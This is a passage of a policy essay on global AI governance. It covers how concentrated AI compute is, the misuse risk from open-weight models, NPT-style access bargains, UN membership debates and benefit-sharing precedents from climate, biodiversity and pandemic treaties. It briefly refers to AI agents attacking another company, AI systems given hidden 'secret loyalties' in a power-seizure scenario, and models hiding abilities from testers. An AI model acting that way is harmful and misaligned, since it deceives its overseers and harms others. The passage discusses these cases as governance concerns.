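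A count of rented hubs had been presented as a share of capacity, though one hub may contain a few hundred chips and another many thousands. The Oxford sample also could not include any Indian, Japanese or Emirati providers, and it leaves out data centres that companies keep for their own use. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu estimate that the nine companies in the sample represent about 70% of the cloud market.

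The claim may still be close to the truth. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies and all Chinese owners together hold about 76% of AI computing power, and smaller American companies own part of the rest. But the coalitions could make their point more accurately by saying that five American companies own over 70%. That figure describes corporate power more precisely and is much less likely to suggest that China has an equal share.

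The Oxford researchers assess control of a data centre separately by its location, its owner's nationality and its chip designer's nationality. American companies had built 63 hubs abroad and Chinese companies 19, and all but three of those Chinese hubs used chips from Nvidia, an American company. A data centre in Nairobi may therefore count as Kenyan, American or both. The owner's nationality matters legally because the United States and China can both compel their companies to hand over data stored in other countries.

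### Does spreading capability spread the means of harm?

The main objection to the argument is that dispersing AI would replace one danger with another. Governments can watch five companies more easily than five million users, and if a model can help someone make a pathogen, each additional holder increases the chance that one of them will try.

Part of this dispersal is already happening. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months, slightly more than in October 2025. If a dangerous ability followed the same pattern, defenders would have about four months between its appearance in a closed model and its appearance in one that anyone could download. That might be long enough to repair well-known software, but it is far too short to build a laboratory network that can detect an unusual epidemic.

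The average delay of four months may not apply to every ability. Heffernan reports that a joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model from China, found it significantly weaker in cyber capabilities than the newest American models. The delay for the most dangerous skills could therefore be longer. It could also shorten without warning if a developer released its best model openly.

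The objection is a strong argument against sharing the weights of the most dangerous models, but a weaker one against the claim that concentration is dangerous, because restricting weights does not stop a plot inside the company that holds them. Concentration has also proved a poor way to contain knowledge. The United States restricts chip exports, yet Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. Extreme concentration of computing power and rapid spread of dangerous models can happen together, and the world seems to be heading towards both.

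The coalitions have not fully addressed this tension. The Forum treats open-source models as necessary for sharing the gains from AI. Yet both networks helped write the Global Network Initiative's civil society read-out, whose red lines include AI that adds to biological or nuclear threats. They have not explained what should happen when an open-weight model crosses that line.

### Use, weights, compute or a say in oversight

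Much of the dispute becomes easier to settle when people specify what they want to spread.

| What countries share | Effect on misuse | Effect on concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model through its owner's service | Limited, because the owner can monitor users and refuse requests | Small, because the owner can withdraw access |
| Model weights | Large for dangerous models, because users can remove safeguards | Moderate: users no longer need the developer, but still need chips |
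| Compute | Depends on who checks what people run | Potentially large, but very expensive |
| A say in oversight | Small, if inspectors protect secrets | Large only if overseers can see inside companies and stop them |

The use of AI is the least expensive part to share and brings most of the everyday benefits. Song and colleagues think deploying AI widely will bring most countries far greater returns than training frontier models. They advise governments to buy systems that allow a change of supplier, and to keep a fallback for services such as health care. These steps would reduce the harm if a system failed or a supplier cut off access, but they would not give countries such as Zambia or Bolivia any influence over what laboratories in California build.

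Sharing weights removes the developer's power to cut users off. But a person with a laptop can run at most a few copies of a small model, while a company with a million chips can run enormous numbers of a large one. Open weights therefore give small groups new ways to do harm while leaving the largest chip owners with most of their advantage. The coalitions recognise part of this when they note that even open-source models often depend on privately owned infrastructure.

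That is why they want a "CERN for AI". The Colossus supercomputer, the world's largest in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and cost about $7 billion. A public facility of that size would have roughly a ninth of the computing power that OpenAI alone used at the end of 2025. It could train useful models in neglected languages and help keep people like Wolovick's students at home, but it could not counterbalance the leading companies. The Forum might not mind, since it prefers "fair and frugal" models to ever larger ones. In that case the facility would address the complaint about exclusion without reducing the danger from frontier AI.

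Operators would still have to decide whose work to accept. Running every project would help criminals as well as researchers, but screening them would require rules about who may refuse a government's request. In September 2026, President Emmanuel Macron invited countries such as India, Brazil and Canada to pool computing power and investment as a "third way". Such a group might gain independence from Washington and Beijing, but it could also become another competitor in the AI race.

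Giving more countries a say in oversight offers the best tradeoff between reducing concentration and limiting misuse, because nobody has to hand over a dangerous model. It also addresses the seizure of power most directly. Plotters would find it harder to hide a system's secret loyalties if evaluators from several countries could examine it. However, the Forum asks for risk assessments of high-risk systems and audits after deployment, and the executive in *AI Behind Closed Doors* never deploys his system publicly. Evaluators would need to see the systems companies use internally, as the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan might.

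Oversight helps less for countries that are losing their bargaining power. A seat on an inspection board does not create jobs or tax revenue, so these countries need a share of the wealth, whether from computing power, local industry or an international fund.

### Access in return for commitments

A possible compromise is to give countries access to advanced AI if they accept safety conditions. Amodei's coalition and the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose both include such offers. The closest precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though the Advisory Body doubted that its nuclear bargain could work for AI. Under the treaty, states renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for a promise of the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses. The five recognised nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

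The record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains evidence for both sides. In the early 1960s, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, though this is partly because of American security guarantees and the cost of the weapons. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Help with civilian nuclear technology can also spread the means to make weapons. India, which never joined, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

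The nuclear powers promised to disarm but have been slow to do so. They still have thousands of warheads, and many other members of the treaty regard the promise as broken. In 2008, the main supplier countries also exempted India from their rules and let it buy civilian nuclear technology without joining the treaty. This gave India a benefit similar to the one that members had accepted decades of restrictions to receive.

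Existing deals for access to AI mostly depend on geopolitical loyalty. Under the Biden administration, an Emirati company promised to keep out Chinese technology in exchange for AI technology from Nvidia and Microsoft. Song and colleagues report that the United Arab Emirates has since accepted export controls and limits on collaboration with China in exchange for access to American computing power. These conditions may serve American security, but they do not require the recipient to test models for dangerous abilities or report accidents. Loyalty also does not guarantee access. Kenya's president attended a state dinner in Washington in 2024, but several months later the United States left Kenya off its list of countries with open access to advanced chips.

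Suppliers could enforce safety conditions on AI more easily than on a nuclear reactor, because a cloud company can suspend a customer within minutes and a reactor is hard to take back. But that power makes the bargain less attractive to the country that accepts it. The American order of June 2026 that cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models showed how suddenly access can end. A government would want a guarantee that its supplier could stop service only for a breach of the safety terms, and an independent body to decide whether a breach had occurred. If suppliers refused, the government could turn to open-weight models that are only a few months behind.

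The two bargains also differ in where the danger lies. The Non-Proliferation Treaty aims mainly to prevent new countries from obtaining nuclear weapons, so its compulsory inspections apply to the states without them. But an accident, a coup or a reckless race could start in the countries that already lead in AI. An agreement that required inspections in Kenya and the United Arab Emirates but not in American and Chinese laboratories would miss the places where AI capability is most concentrated.

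## Does universal membership make AI governance stronger or weaker?

An inspection agreement needs the United States and China, but it is less clear what it would gain from the other 191 UN members. Economists who study global public goods, which benefit every country once someone provides them, approach such questions by asking how many countries have to contribute.

### How many countries does a problem need?

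In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods by what it takes to supply them. Some need only a single best effort. If one country deflected an asteroid, it would protect everyone. Others depend on the sum of many efforts. Every cut in carbon emissions helps, though large emitters matter most. A third group depends on the weakest effort. Smallpox could have spread again from any country where it still circulated, so eradication succeeded only when health workers stopped it in Somalia, where the last natural case occurred in 1977.

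Barrett adds mutual restraint, where states agree not to do something such as testing nuclear weapons, and coordination, where they gain by using the same standard. AI governance includes problems of all five kinds.

| What the problem requires | Example in AI | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| A single best effort | A reliable way to detect that a model is hiding an ability | One capable laboratory, if it shares the method |
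| The sum of efforts | Finding unsafe answers in hundreds of languages | As many countries as possible |
| Compliance by the weakest | Keeping the weights of a dangerous model off the internet | Everyone who holds such weights |
| Mutual restraint | Slowing a race to build more powerful systems | Everyone who could win the race |
| Coordination | A common definition of a serious incident | Most of those who report incidents |

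The weakest-link argument that supporters of universal membership often rely on requires the participation of every party that could cause the harm, which is not the same as every state. When a developer finishes a new model, perhaps a handful of companies could leak it. The number of parties that could cause the harm grows as more countries learn to build equivalent models.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas treats AI governance as a collective action problem and compares it to running the internet and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Chesterman objects that knowing who has to take part doesn't explain why they would, since the states and companies with power over AI may have little incentive to use it for a common purpose. A laboratory that could provide the single best effort may prefer to keep its method secret.

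### Do wider agreements ask for less?

In the early 1990s, scholars of international law noticed that states obey most of their treaties. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that this is largely because many treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. They measured the depth of an agreement by how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. A deeper agreement gives members more reason to cheat, so it needs stronger enforcement.

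In universal forums, the states that least want to change can insist on weaker terms, especially where decisions require consensus, and a larger membership is likely to include more of these states. In a 1998 paper, the same three researchers proposed starting with the states that want the most cooperation and admitting others gradually. Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies follows a similar sequence.

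The political scientist Michael Gilligan argued in 2004 that wide membership trades off against strong obligations only when every member must accept the same ones. If obligations can differ, a reluctant state can join on lighter terms without weakening anyone else's. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, gave developing countries ten extra years to make their cuts. Every UN member has joined, and governments later tightened the protocol from a 50% reduction in the main chemicals to a complete phase-out. But manufacturers could switch to other chemicals, while a government that gives up a more powerful AI system has no comparable substitute.

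### When universal rules reduce more risk

An example with invented numbers shows when wider membership is worth somewhat weaker commitments. Suppose three countries build frontier systems, and 40 others could host a developer, rent it computing power or copy its models. Without an agreement, the three account for 90 units of risk and the 40 others for 10.

The builders could form a strict club whose rules remove 80% of the risk from work inside their borders. All countries could instead adopt a single rule that removes only 40%, because reluctant states weakened it. The two could also be combined, with strict rules for the builders and the lenient rule for everyone else. The table shows the risk that remains if developers respond to a strict club by moving some of their work to other countries.

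| Share of the builders' work that moves | Strict club only | Lenient universal rule only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 60 | 24 |
| One third | 52 | 60 | 36 |
| Two thirds | 76 | 60 | 48 |

The club removes more risk than the lenient universal rule until about 44% of the work moves outside the club. Even if no work moved, copying of open-weight models could raise the risk in the other 40 countries. That risk would have to grow from 10 units to more than 90 before the lenient rule removed more than the club. If governments agreed on a universal rule that removed 60% of the risk, it would remove more than the club once the risk in those countries passed 30 units.

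The value of universal rules depends on how easily AI work can move between countries. Camelli and de Mooij cite a finding that more than 150 countries have no computing hubs for AI work, so a developer that needs hundreds of thousands of chips has few places to go, though it could rent chips abroad much sooner than it could build a data centre. Anyone can copy an open-weight model in hours, so universal rules are more valuable for controlling copies than for controlling the largest training runs.

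The example leaves out the other 150 UN members because they add no risk, and their signatures would not lower any figure in the table. Some may become hosts later. Until then, the reasons to include them are that they are exposed to harm and have a right to be heard. These are good reasons, but they do not show that inclusion makes the rules more effective.

### What the first Dialogue achieved

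The sources disagree about how many states took part in Geneva in July 2026. CADE Project, reporting on the Co-Chairs' summary, counts delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. Tanner and colleagues write that the UN convened all 193 member states.

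These figures may measure different things. The figure of 163 refers to delegations, while the higher count refers to representatives from more than 170 countries and may include business people or academics whose governments sent nobody. Similarly, 4,200 may include people who registered but did not come, or who attended other events that week, though none of these sources explains the difference. The best figure for government attendance is 163, which means that about one in six of the 193 states that could attend was absent.

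More than 1,000 organisations took part, and Global Network Initiative reports that over half the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. Civil society groups submitted more than any other kind of participant.

The Co-Chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. UN Innovation Network gives its four areas of emerging convergence:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries build capacity as well as gain access.
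- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so they need sustained investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, require attention throughout the life of an AI system.
- Governing AI is too large a task for any one government, company or institution, and the UN, to which every country belongs, is well placed to bring them together.

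By Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's measure, this is very shallow, because no government would have to change its behaviour to accept any of the four. Guterres had asked for much more when the meeting opened: a pledge on child safety, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, controls on autonomous weapons and renewable power for every AI data centre by 2030. The convergences include the general aims of child protection and access but none of these specific commitments.

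Joris de Mooij reaches a similar conclusion in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026). He thinks the UN's strength is that it brings all countries together on formally equal terms, but that this also makes it hard for them to agree on more than the least ambitious countries will accept. He sees the months before the second Dialogue as the real test.

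In an essay for the Global Network Initiative, Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab also found that the use of AI in war and for domestic surveillance was largely missing from the Dialogue. Participants discussed concentration and corporate responsibility but seldom named the companies or governments that had caused a harm and should answer for it. Aneja and Gupta also criticise the assumption that more access to AI is always desirable, since it leaves out who profits and whether the technology works. They note that researchers had documented many of these harms well before the Dialogue existed.

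Universal membership only partly explains the Dialogue's limits. When states wrote its terms, they excluded military AI and gave the Dialogue no power to adopt rules, so even ten like-minded governments could not have reached a binding agreement there. The absence of domestic surveillance is more consistent with the theory that broad membership weakens agreements, because the topic was within the Dialogue's remit and many participating governments practise it. Small groups have also produced shallow results. The G7's code for AI developers is voluntary, and the Paris summit's statement asked for little, yet two important countries did not sign it.

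### Universality without the United States

The United States began to oppose the new UN process before the Global Dialogue launched in September 2025. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces this opposition to a Security Council debate the day before the launch. At the New Delhi summit the following February, White House adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

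He spoke eight days after the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the Scientific Panel. AP (2026) reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, told the Assembly that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". She said Washington would work with like-minded nations instead, and urged the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. Two American researchers, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, nevertheless serve on the Panel.

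Her complaint about dictation makes more sense as a warning about what the two bodies could become than as a description of them, because the Panel may not prescribe policy and the Dialogue may not adopt rules. In a forum where each state has one vote, countries that build no frontier systems could outvote those that do. The Russian draft that split the Assembly's Second Committee in November 2026 shows how this might develop. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) that the draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a small group of countries and corporations. The draft would not bind anyone, but the United States could reasonably see itself as the target.

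The United States has not boycotted the process completely. Aneja and Gupta write of its "absence" from Geneva, but Tanner and colleagues report that Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke there about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The meeting drew more than 60 ministers, but the United States sent an adviser. In September, President Donald Trump told the Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

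A universal rule loses much of its effect without the leading AI state. In the numerical example, suppose the United States accounted for 60 of the builders' 90 units and stayed outside the lenient rule. Total risk would fall from 100 units to only 84, even if every other country complied.

The other members could still agree on definitions, share warnings and set conditions for selling AI in their own markets, which American companies would have to meet. Powerful states also sometimes follow rules they have not formally accepted. The United States never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea but treats most of it as customary law, largely because freedom of navigation suits its navy. An AI rule would need to offer Washington a similar advantage. A common channel for reporting attacks by AI agents might do so, since American companies and agencies are targets too, but a limit on American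 training runs would not.

### Do formal seats become influence?

A vote gives a government influence only if the government uses it. When the Assembly appointed the Panel, 72 of its 193 members neither voted nor abstained. Just over 40 countries joined early consultations on the Dialogue, according to the UN Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), which summarises a meeting of diplomats and experts that February. Those countries make up about a fifth of the UN's members, though the G77 spoke for many others. A small state gains influence by speaking through a group, but it may have to drop demands that the rest of the group rejects, as the G77's silence on human rights suggests.

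Time is also scarce in a large meeting. If all 163 delegations had spoken for three minutes each, the speeches would have taken more than eight hours of the two-day Dialogue. Camelli and de Mooij had warned in January against two days of scripted national statements. The organisers held panels and thematic sessions, but the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* shows that governments were still working through the first day's speakers list on the second afternoon.

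Two other large digital conferences in Geneva overlapped with the Dialogue that week. The overlap saves a poor country an extra airfare but makes it harder for a small delegation to keep up. Travel support still depends on donors. Diplomats at the UN Foundation's meeting asked for hybrid sessions that officials could join from their capitals, a predictable timetable and training for negotiators. These measures are cheap compared with computing power and would help the states that are most often absent.

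Expertise is harder to provide. Camelli and de Mooij warn that smaller states may have to negotiate with technology companies as well as other governments, because technical knowledge gives the companies political influence. Some companies already have privileged access within the UN system. The International Telecommunication Union's AI for Good Global Commission, which first met in Geneva in July, has about 44 members, including executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Presidents or prime ministers of countries such as Togo and Namibia are also members, but most states are not represented.

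Okolo and Raji suggest that inclusion should require more than attendance. Countries should help shape agreements from the start, not join meetings on the sidelines or sign texts that others have drafted. The Dialogue meets this standard in one respect, because it gives small states such as El Salvador and Saint Kitts and Nevis a turn as Co-Chair. But a Co-Chair can only record agreement that already exists, and it is unclear how much the written suggestions from Africa and Asia affected the result.

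### Clubs that report to a universal forum

Several proposals try to keep the speed of small groups while giving other countries some control over those groups. At an expert meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise, one participant said the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, like the conductor of an orchestra, without creating new frameworks. The Dialogue made a modest start with a closing session called the "Dialogue of Dialogues", where people from different initiatives described their work.

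A stronger version would require clubs such as the network of safety institutes, the G7 and China's WAICO to report to the Dialogue every year. Each could describe what it had tested, which rules it had adopted and how another country could join. Governments outside the club could then question it in public. Reports would need to leave out details that help attackers, and participants in the same expert meeting suggested separating what developers should tell everyone from what they should tell only evaluators and public institutions. They also warned that incompatible methods of reporting incidents would make comparisons unreliable. Agreeing on common definitions is a coordination problem that a universal forum is well placed to solve.

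Camelli and de Mooij want a more ambitious "Global AI Governance Roadmap", a single framework with annexes. One annex would set up common tests for frontier models, with shared risk categories and thresholds for disclosure. Others would cover access to computing power, government use of AI, information integrity and the compatibility of national rules. The last would compare three ways to coordinate institutions: a council, a mechanism among UN agencies or an observatory. If states could join the annexes separately, they could take on different obligations, as Gilligan had in mind.

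The plan would probably need a new mandate. The Dialogue does not negotiate agreements, and the Assembly has authorised it to meet only once more. The Panel could supply evidence for the tests, but helping to set disclosure thresholds might breach its duty to avoid prescribing policy.

Aneja and Gupta propose permanent regional forums with enough money and authority to shape the central Dialogue's priorities, so that evidence could come from places where people use AI systems. Small delegations could also reach regional meetings more easily. The forums would do more to improve representation than to manage frontier risk, since no African or Latin American forum could inspect a laboratory in California.

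The Financial Action Task Force shows that a club's rules can spread far beyond its members. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards against money laundering, mostly through regional bodies. In 2005, the Security Council strongly urged every state to apply them. A bad review has consequences because banks become cautious about the country concerned. Much of the harm falls on poor countries, which have little say over the standards. An AI club that reported to the Dialogue would be fairer if outsiders could propose changes to its rules before it applied them to anyone else.

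The United States might refuse to let its own initiatives report to the UN. Other members, such as Britain or Kenya in the network of safety institutes, could report on their part of the work, but they could not disclose American test results without permission.

### What the Security Council could do

The Security Council, which can bind every state, first discussed the risks of AI in 2023. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that in September 2025 the Council's members still disagreed about whether to centralise governance or leave it to national frameworks.

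A year later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed the Council. Anthropic's Amodei suggested "narrow" agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). He also wanted common standards for testing models and better ways to evaluate them. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, but its head, Clément Delangue, said the biggest risk was the unequal distribution of powerful AI, not powerful AI itself, and defended open-source models as part of the answer. A treaty on testing would be harder to write if it had to satisfy both Amodei and Delangue.

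Governments also disagreed. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that France asked for an international framework to regulate AI and China called for stronger rules and emergency response mechanisms. The United States opposed a global regulatory body and wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing best practices. Britain said it would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027, which would return the subject to a forum with limited membership.

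Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 is a useful precedent. It obliges every state to prohibit terrorists and other non-state groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which already covers a terrorist who uses AI to make a pathogen. A new resolution would add more if it required governments to make developers test whether their models can help make pathogens and secure the ones that can. The United States might accept such a duty, since it proposed Resolution 1540 and would not have to submit to a new regulator.

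When the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004, some states complained that fifteen governments were making law for everyone. Many governments later struggled to pass and enforce the required legislation because they lacked staff and expertise. A binding AI resolution would face the same problem, because a government without technical staff cannot check whether a developer has tested its model properly. Supporters of inclusion would also have to accept universal obligations from one of the UN's least inclusive bodies, on which no African or Latin American country has a permanent seat.

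Because its permanent members hold vetoes, the Security Council is much more likely to act against terrorists than to restrain an American or Chinese developer. After a serious incident, it could still ask the Panel for urgent briefings and give the affected countries a public hearing, even if a permanent member blocked further action.

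## What climate, biodiversity and pandemic treaties teach about sharing AI's benefits

Inclusion-first supporters want benefit-sharing as well as seats in UN forums, because a seat does not bring a country money or computing power. Benefit-sharing is a rule or fund by which those who profit from a technology pass part of the gain to others. Governments have already tried benefit-sharing for climate change, genetic resources and viruses. The results range from more than $100 billion a year in climate finance to a biodiversity fund that collected $10,588 in its first 20 months.

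### Climate finance

In the 1992 UN climate convention, states accepted "common but differentiated responsibilities". Every country must act on climate change, but rich countries must do more, because they produced most of the past emissions and have more money and technology. The convention lists about two dozen rich countries that must help developing countries with the costs. It also recognises that how much developing countries do will depend on whether that help arrives.

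The UN climate convention does not set an amount for climate finance. In Copenhagen in 2009, rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 from public and private sources. They did not divide the sum among themselves, so nobody could prove which countries had paid too little. The OECD counted $83.3 billion in 2020 and $115.9 billion in 2022, the first year they met the goal.

Even that total is disputed, because the OECD counts loans at face value although the recipients have to repay them. Loans made up 69% of the public money in 2022. The charity Oxfam estimated the real value of the support at $28 billion to $35 billion. The 2009 pledge had no agreed accounting rules, so both sides can defend their figures.

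The Green Climate Fund, which governments created in 2010, distributes part of the climate money for developing countries. Developed and developing countries each hold half of the 24 seats on its board, which gives recipients more control than they have over most aid. By mid-2025 the board had approved about $18 billion for more than 300 projects. But contributions are voluntary, and equal board seats do not help much if the largest donor stops paying. The United States pledged $3 billion in 2014 and had paid $2 billion by the end of 2023. In January 2026 it announced that it was leaving both the fund and the UN climate convention.

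At the 2024 climate summit in Baku, governments set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035 in climate finance for developing countries, with rich countries "taking the lead". Developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion. The final text includes that figure only as an aim for "all actors", public and private, which makes no one responsible for it. India's delegate called the outcome an "optical illusion".

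The donor list is another problem with copying this model for AI. It still reflects the world of 1992, so it includes Greece and Portugal but not China, South Korea or the United Arab Emirates. An AI fund could base contributions on computing power instead. If it needed $1 billion a year and used the Scientific Panel's estimates, the United States would owe about $750 million, China $150 million and everyone else $100 million. Computing power would be a fairer measure of who gains from AI, but the United States and China could each refuse to pay. China has so far presented itself as a partner of developing countries, not as a donor with obligations.

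The ozone treaty, the Montreal Protocol, has a better-designed fund. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recommends the treaty as a model for AI, partly because its technology transfer and financial help made cooperation attractive to developing countries. Since 1991, rich countries have paid the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, which are the extra costs to a developing country of following the rules, such as converting a refrigerator factory to safer chemicals. Each donor's share is based on the scale the UN uses for its own budget. The fund therefore has a defined bill and a way to divide it, which the $100 billion pledge lacked.

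China and India joined the Montreal Protocol only after its members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help developing countries phase out ozone-depleting chemicals. Both could have built large industries around those chemicals, so rich countries had good reason to pay them not to. A small island state has no such bargaining power over climate change, because its own emissions are too small to make much difference.

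### Genetic resources and the Cali Fund

Companies use plants, animals and microbes to develop medicines, cosmetics and crops. Before the 1990s they could often take samples from a tropical country and owe it nothing. The Convention on Biological Diversity, in force since 1993, recognises each state's sovereign rights over its genetic resources, though the United States has never joined it. The Nagoya Protocol, which took effect in 2014, requires a company to get permission before collecting a sample and to agree with the provider on how to share any benefits.

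Benefit-sharing can work when a company needs a physical material that it can get from only one place. Rooibos tea grows commercially only in a small part of South Africa. Under a 2019 agreement based on South African law, the industry pays the Khoi and San peoples, whose ancestors first used the plant, 1.5% of the price that farmers receive. The first annual payment was about 12 million rand, or roughly $700,000.

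The system breaks down once someone reads an organism's genetic code and puts it online as what researchers call digital sequence information. A company that downloads the sequence does not need the sample, so it may never ask the country of origin for permission. According to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026), users download data from the three main public databases 34 million times a year, and only 16% of the sequences are labelled with a country of origin.

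Governments created the Cali Fund in 2024 to get around this. Large companies in industries that depend on genetic sequence data should pay it 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue, so no one has to trace sequences to their users. A company counts as large if it exceeds two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Mondaq's *The Cali Fund And DSI* points out that the sales figure includes products that have nothing to do with genetic data. Half of the money is meant for Indigenous peoples and local communities.

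The fund's designers mentioned $1 billion a year as a possible income. By 10 November 2026, five small companies had paid the $10,588, and no large pharmaceutical, agricultural or biotechnology company had paid anything. UA.News' *Cali Fund receives $7,085 against annual $1bn target* (2026) cites a calculation by the research group Zero Carbon Analytics that the 15 largest drug companies could have contributed $756 million based on their 2025 results. One percent of their combined profit of about $161 billion would be $1.6 billion, so the estimate evidently assumes that most would choose the cheaper option of paying 0.1% of revenue.

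The obvious reason for the shortfall is that payment is voluntary. Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI says in The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* that a company may ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. At the time of the October summit, no country had a law encouraging payment. The drug industry also objects to the rule itself. It argues that a charge on total revenue is disproportionate because not every medicine depends on sequence data, and that companies might pay twice because countries such as Brazil and India have their own benefit-sharing laws.

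Some of these complaints are reasonable, but the total-revenue rule exists because nobody can reliably trace who used which sequence. A narrower rule would be fairer to each company but much easier to evade.

Governments tried to settle the rules at a summit in Armenia in October 2026, but Asianet Newsable reports that they postponed the main decisions, including who should pay and how much, until 2028. By then, twelve years will have passed since governments first discussed the problem. Krone's *Nicht einmal 10.000 Euro* reports that Austria's agriculture minister, who negotiated on the European Union's team, called the talks a success in a press release and said governments had agreed to divide the money equally between states and Indigenous peoples.

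The High Seas Treaty, which took effect in January 2026, covers marine life beyond any country's waters. No state owns this life, so no state can sell permission to collect it. Scientists must notify an international clearing house before and after they collect samples, and the resulting data must be public. Poorer countries are also to receive training, technology and a share of any money earned.

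At first, governments will provide that money, with each developed country that joins paying into a special fund half as much as it contributes to the treaty's regular budget. The members can later decide to link payments to commercial use, by a three-quarters majority if they cannot reach consensus, and a country that disagrees can delay applying the decision to itself for up to four years. The treaty is too new to have a record, but it avoids the Cali Fund's worst weakness because an initial payment is due even if no company volunteers.

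Developing countries obtained these terms as part of a package. Many rich states wanted a way to create protected areas in the open ocean and needed broad support for it.

### Viruses and vaccines

Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the World Health Organization (WHO). It had learned that an Australian company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. The refusal alarmed other governments because vaccine makers need current strains and Indonesia had many of the human cases.

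After four years of talks, governments adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. Under it, laboratories in WHO's network continue to share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. To receive them, a vaccine maker must sign a contract with WHO and choose at least two commitments from a list, such as donating 10% of its vaccine output during a pandemic or reserving 10% for WHO at affordable prices. Companies that use the network also pay a combined total of about $28 million a year, half of what the network cost to run during the negotiations.

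The framework's contracts are binding even though it is not a treaty, and companies have paid most of the money. This makes it the most successful of these arrangements that depend on private companies. Its main promise is untested because there has been no flu pandemic since 2009.

The WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework covers only influenza, so no comparable arrangement existed when COVID-19 appeared. Chinese scientists published the new virus's genetic code in January 2020, and the American company Moderna designed its vaccine from the sequence within days. Rich countries then bought most of the early doses. COVAX, the international scheme meant to supply everyone, had planned to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach one billion until January 2022. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. When scientists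 in Botswana and South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other governments responded with travel bans.

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 to prevent this from happening again. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they produce them. They would donate at least half of that, or 10% of production, and WHO could buy the rest at affordable prices. But governments left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and no country can sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished.

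Countries negotiating the pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and gave themselves another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two main proposals, one from African countries and one from the European Union. Both include a WHO-coordinated laboratory network and binding contracts with users. They differ over where countries should keep samples and data, and when a company's duty to share begins. Under the African proposal, states or regions would keep control of the material, and a manufacturer would need one agreement with them for access and another with WHO for sharing benefits (UA.News, *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*).

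Most of the remaining disputes concern whether anyone could enforce the bargain. More than 80 states proposed standard contracts in December 2025, while others want the annex to set only minimum requirements, leaving WHO to negotiate with each manufacturer separately. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Anonymity would make it hard for WHO to show that a company had used the system and owed something in return. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that negotiators have also considered leaving influenza out of the annex.

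The latest round of talks on the WHO pandemic agreement ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports "significant progress" and three more sessions before the new deadline in May 2027. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left WHO in January 2026.

### Why some sharing rules work better than others

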